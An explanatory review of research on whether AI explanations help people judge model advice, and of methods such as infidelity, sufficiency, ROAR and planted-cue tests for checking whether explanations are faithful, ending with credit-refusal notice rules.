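In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better when they can see how a model works. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions.

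People who were shown the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were shown the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's formula corrected this price less than people who didn't, even though the formula makes the flaw easy to find. In the third experiment, people gave their own estimates before being introduced to the model, and there was no such difference between the groups.

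Professionals can misjudge explanations too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a readable additive model to look for common problems, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists tend to over-trust these tools. This fits the rules of thumb practitioners reported using when explanations conflict.

### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

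Several early studies found that people made better decisions when a model gave them advice with explanations than when they had no help. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model alone would have done better still. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's advice and explanations, but the model alone was right 87% of the time.

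Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people and kept about 100 per condition after screening. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They received advice from RoBERTa, an early language model. The study mainly compared advice that came with a confidence score to the same advice with an explanation added.

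On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the model was wrong. Most people found those errors easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on the model less.

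When an expert chose which passages of beer reviews to highlight as explanations, 70% of participants called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence score. The expert's explanations did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have recommended explanations to help clinicians catch a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised study published in 2023. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some of the AI advice the clinicians received came from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations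 clearly pointed to irrelevant details such as low bone density.

Without advice, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. Advice changed it as follows:

| Advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, and this gain was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is possible but a full recovery is very unlikely.

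Other medical studies show that much of a gain can come from the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment where 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction. It rose to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but this further gain was not significant. The same review describes a trial with 118 non-experts, in which counterfactual images improved understanding, trust and satisfaction more than LIME did. However, the participants were not clinicians, and higher satisfaction may not lead to better diagnoses.

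*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explained advice improved diagnosis, but the study tested only correct advice, so p = 1 in the formula above. In that case, anything that makes people more willing to accept advice will raise their accuracy.

### Explanations written by language models

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with a language model's help. When the model explained its answers, people relied more on both correct and incorrect ones. Links to sources also increased reliance on correct answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself. That result is less certain,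 because only three of the 12 explanations for incorrect answers contained a contradiction.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants answered once alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heat map:

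| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate, while the explanation only made them more confident.

The same researchers found a large benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. They gave 80 people advice from ChatGPT-5, choosing questions so that 60% of the advice was correct. People who saw only the model's answers scored 48.5%, and those who also saw its written explanations scored 72.5%. Explanations led people to accept 89.2% of the correct advice instead of 62.5%, which accounts for 16 points of the 24-point gain. The other 8 points came from questions the model got wrong, where people found the right answer 47.5% of the time instead of 27.5%.

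This is good evidence that an explanation can help people more than a prediction alone, but each group had only 20 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. A third group saw short explanations by human experts, taken from Bansal and colleagues' study, and scored 55.5%. The experts' explanations were at most two sentences long, so the model's may have helped more because they covered more of the argument. Readers can also check a verbal argument against a verbal question, which is harder to do with a visual pattern.

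*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems that participants mostly could not solve. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged answers to Indian engineering entrance exam questions from DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
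|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full written reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with arguments on both sides. These results don't support the study's conclusion that written reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides improve their judgement. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of 7 points could easily be chance.

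The participants' ratings show more clearly how plausibility can differ from faithfulness. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written that argument after seeing the answer. The figure for the full reasoning was 56.5%.

People also miss many flaws in written reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people each a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, along with a model's reasoning. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% said it contained an error, but only 39% did when it left out an essential step. With no planted flaw, 16% did. The difficulty of spotting omissions matters because explanations can leave out a real influence on the answer, as many did in the hint experiments.

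Making people more suspicious of AI advice doesn't necessarily help them judge when it is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people received a disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but in general none made people better at relying on the advice only when it was right.

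### What the combined studies show

Meta-analyses combine many experiments by expressing each effect in standard deviations. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covered 27 articles on classification tasks:

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

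An effect of 0.52 would move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th, and an effect of 0.09 only to the 54th, so most of the benefit comes from the advice. The 0.09 may be an overestimate, because the effect was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and a non-significant 0.05 in those with the lowest. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

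*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so its results mostly describe older systems. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Whether the AI provided explanations made no significant difference. However, combinations did better than either alone when people were better than the AI. In one bird identification task, people alone scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they scored 90%.

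Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and offer a more hopeful interpretation. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

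Feedback could help, because people can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But none of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, and adding explanations to the confidence score still didn't help.

### Why explanations may fail to help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overloaded people with numbers and distracted them from the odd apartment. In their fourth experiment, with 800 people, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the two groups did not differ significantly when there was one. This supports the overload theory, though the warning also told people that the combination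 mattered, and some may have already noticed the combination but ignored it.

The fourth experiment also tested whether anchoring caused the effect. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate. People who knew the formula may have guessed a high price and then stayed close to it. The effect remained when the fourth experiment left out this step, so anchoring cannot be the whole cause.

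People may also save effort by judging an explanation on its style. Park and colleagues found that a confident tone reduced the odds of noticing an error by about 39% but left trust unchanged. A reduction of that size would lower a 60% chance of noticing an error to about 48%. Detection rates stayed about the same when the researchers excluded the fastest responses, so haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people missed errors.

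Kim and colleagues suggest that people may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study, confidence rose, which fits this idea, but the content of the explanations may have persuaded people instead. An experiment could separate these two possibilities by giving some participants an explanation of the same length with no relevant content.

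An explanation can also reveal a fault in a form that people cannot use. A heat map that highlights bone on a chest X-ray shows which part of the image affected the prediction. It doesn't show that the model treated low bone density as evidence of a disease, so a clinician has to work that out and then decide whether to reject the model's advice.

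## How can an explanation be tested before it is relied on?

Users' reactions don't show whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers have to test it against the model itself. They usually have no correct explanation to compare it with. Instead, they change the input and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies, or they train a model built so that they already know what its output depends on, and check whether the explanation matches.

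### Do the scores predict changes in the output?

Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats feature scores as predictions of how the output will change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the formula as

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

where x is the input, s is the model's score for its prediction, and I is the amount by which the tester changes each feature. The product φ·I is the fall in the score that the explanation predicts, and the expression in square brackets is the fall that actually happens. The average E runs over a set of changes that the tester chooses. An infidelity of 0 means that every prediction was exactly right.

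The choice of changes can decide which explanation wins. Take a model with three on-off features:

s = 0.6 × (A or B) + 0.4 × C

Here "A or B" equals 1 if at least one of the two is 1. When all three features are 1, the output is 1, and the Shapley values with a baseline of zero are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A rival explanation scores each feature by how much the output falls when that feature alone is set to 0, which gives 0, 0 and 0.4.

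| Scores for A, B and C | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing every possible group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0, 0, 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |

Removing one feature at a time never reveals that A and B together contribute 0.6, so it favours the rival explanation. Removing groups of features favours the Shapley values. If the tester only removes all three features at once, any scores that sum to 1 look perfect, including the absurd 1, 0, 0. An infidelity score therefore means little unless the tester's changes resemble the ones the user cares about.

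### Are the cited features enough, and are they needed?

Some explanations only list the important features, without scores. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two tests for such lists in 2020:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(the input with only the cited features)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(the input without the cited features)

A low sufficiency score is good, because it means that the cited features can support the prediction without help. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because it means that the prediction suffers without them. The two tests can disagree, as the same model shows when all its inputs are 1:

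| Features cited | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| A and B | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| A and C | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| A, B and C | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Citing feature A does better than citing feature C on the sufficiency test but worse on the comprehensiveness test. Longer lists don't remove the conflict, since "A and C" does better than "A and B" on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. Citing every feature does best on both tests but explains nothing, so a fair comparison needs lists of equal length.

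A's comprehensiveness score is 0 because B serves as its backup. Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that when either of two inputs is enough, a deletion test wrongly scores whichever one it removes first as useless. Ablation inside a network has the same problem.

Infidelity can also conflict with both of the other tests. Shanklin and colleagues built a four-feature model and three explanations of one of its outputs, and each of the three tests ranked a different explanation first. The model is an ordinary one in which switching a feature on never lowers the output.

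### Deleting inputs and retraining

Tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness also run the model on inputs unlike its training data, as shuffling correlated features does. If the prediction changes when most of a photograph is greyed out, the model may have lost information it needed or may just be reacting to an unusual input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information was still there.

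They built a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", around this finding:

1. Train a network and score every pixel in the training and test images.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, such as the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the explanation method's result.

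By this standard, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants did far better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

However, retraining means that the test no longer examines the original model, as with dropping a feature and refitting. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset than a measure of one particular model. If a model uses only feature A, but feature B is an exact copy, a model retrained without A can switch to B, and the test would reject the correct explanation. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeat the test at several levels of deletion, in the hope that accuracy will drop sharply once all the copies are gone.

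Their own demonstration of why retraining is necessary also shows that retraining changes the question. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried signal, and deleted the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a fault in the deletion test. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they began deleting the signal features. But all 16 features shared a common disturbance, and the best linear model uses the 12 to subtract it, like the suppressor variable in the earlier example. The original model did rely on those 12 features, though a retrained model could manage without them.

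ROAR can also give an explanation a better score because of the shape of the region it marks for deletion. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of deleting half of each bird photograph without using the model. A network retrained on photographs missing scattered random pixels was 71% accurate. One retrained on photographs missing a single random rectangle of the same total size was only 28% accurate, because a network can fill in scattered gaps more easily than a missing head or wing.

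They then blurred the importance maps from several methods before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. It still improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later version of the test. This casts some doubt on the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects. A fairer comparison would have every method delete regions of a similar shape.

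### Planting a known cue

Another approach is to train a model for which the right explanation is known in advance. The experimenter adds an artificial cue, such as a watermark, to the training data, makes sure the model has to use it, and checks whether the explanation identifies it.

A cue that merely correlates with the label is not enough to test an explanation, because the model might ignore it. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier benchmark, which assumed that a classifier of dogs and birds relied on the background. They showed that a model trained on the same data could do well using the animals alone. They also criticise *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) on similar grounds. That study found that some methods are more likely than others to highlight features that don't matter.

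Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the original evidence first. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. A two-class model that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the cue.

Researchers trained 100 models to distinguish similar bird species in images with an added cue, which was a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the models exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these, nearly all of the importance should have fallen inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, but when the region covered 40% of the image, it put only 69% of the importance there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was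 present than at showing that its absence had led to the other label.

Attention weights, which a network uses to combine the words of a text, did worse. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" or "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The models were more than 97% accurate, so they had to be using these words. Yet over 11 training runs, the words received an average of 10.3% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text.

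Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an explanation method before using it, by training a model that must rely on a known cue, such as a watermark, and checking whether the method finds that cue. If it doesn't, that is good evidence against the method for that kind of cue. Success is weaker evidence in the method's favor, because the deployed model differs from the test model and may have learned a subtler cue.

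### When testers do not know what to look for

Engineers want explanations to reveal shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether they do, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. They counted a model as relying on one of these cues if adding it to other images switched the model's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them.

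When the researchers knew about the tag and examined images that contained it, the importance maps highlighted it, but they also did so for models that ignored it. The plain gradient's maps for the dog photographs scored 0.71 for visual similarity (1 means identical) to a perfect map of the tag when the model used the tag, and 0.76 when it didn't. An engineer therefore could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the model used it. No method reliably revealed the blurred background.

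They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings for models that relied on a planted cue, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation shown | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 3 | 3 |
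| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

People tended to reject the faulty model only if they had been warned and were shown how strongly its output depended on named concepts. TCAV measures this dependence for concepts that the user has defined with example images, so somebody has to think of the tag before TCAV can test for it.

The explanations were of some use to people who had no warning. Their median rating of the flawed model was 3, one point lower than with no explanation. For the training images, this may have been general suspicion, because people also gave a sound model a 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV they gave the sound model a 4, so these explanations may have raised some justified doubt. A rating of 3 would not necessarily stop anyone from using the model, though. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different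 measure for unknown cues and argues that some post hoc explanations may detect them.

### Choosing the test to fit the claim

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single measure of faithfulness is the correct one, because a list of features can be read as more than one claim. Listing A could mean that the prediction depends on A, or that A is enough to support it. In the model with three features, the first claim is false, while the second is true of the 0.6 that A can support alone. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give different results because they test different claims, so more precise measurement would not reconcile them.

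Their framework describes a test by three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original
- what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour
- how to combine the results into one number

The paper rewrites eight published measures in this form. Infidelity, for example, uses a chosen set of changes, penalises the squared error of each prediction, and takes the average. Tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR, fall outside the framework because it assumes a fixed model.

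The paper justifies the choices by what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules that govern it and its purpose. The paper's example is the notice that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit.

### The reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. In its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. But a lender cannot just cite its internal policies or a failing score, as America's Credit Unions'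 *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out.

This duty remains, but the rules around it have changed. In 2025 the bureau withdrew guidance stating that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the bureau removed the "effects test" in April 2026. Under that test, a neutral policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. Shanklin and colleagues note that the notice requirement and the ban on deliberate discrimination are still in place.

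The regulation does not prescribe a method for choosing reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants, and the two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose each late payment lowers the score by 10 points, and each 10 percentage points of credit utilisation, the share of available credit in use, lowers it by 5. An applicant has two late payments and 60% utilisation. If applicants who only just passed average one late payment and 30% utilisation, she lost 10 more points than they did on late payments and 15 more on utilisation, so utilisation is the main reason. If all applicants average 0.2 late payments and 30% utilisation, the differences are 18 and 15, so late payments are the main reason.

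Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with people close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and show the applicant where she fell short. They apply this idea to a procedure, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference profile. The procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a stronger one, set at the 75th percentile of every feature in the favourable direction.

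Interactions between factors are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation raise the log-odds of default (a scale on which higher means riskier) by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 on their own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5 on their own.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
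|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries but leave out utilisation. If the utilisation figure in her credit file were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help her most. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it would fail if the model applied the penalty when either of two factors was bad. If both were bad, correcting one would change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this "A or B" problem unresolved, so their framework can expose a questionable choice but doesn't always supply a better one.

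Some states are adding their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in such decisions, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors. An applicant could then find the incorrect utilisation figure even if the notice did not mention it.

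The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar duty on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm or listing every step of the calculation is not enough. "Length of residence" alone would probably not meet this standard, since it doesn't show how the company used the information.

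### A checklist

People can manipulate explanations while leaving a model's predictions unchanged, so all these tests assume good faith.

| Claim | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| The explanation reflects what the model learned | Compare it with explanations of randomised copies of the model |
| The order of the features is not due to chance | Rerun the method with new random seeds and background data |
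| The scores predict how the output will change | Measure infidelity on the changes that matter to the user |
| The prediction depends on the cited features | Measure comprehensiveness, and delete possible backups together |
| The cited features are enough for the prediction | Measure sufficiency |
| The features carry information that the data does not duplicate elsewhere | Remove them and retrain |
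| The method would reveal an unknown shortcut | Plant a cue and don't tell the testers what it is |
| These are the main reasons for a refusal | Compare the applicant with people who were only just approved, and check for interactions |
| The explanation holds for other good models | Retrain the model several times and compare |
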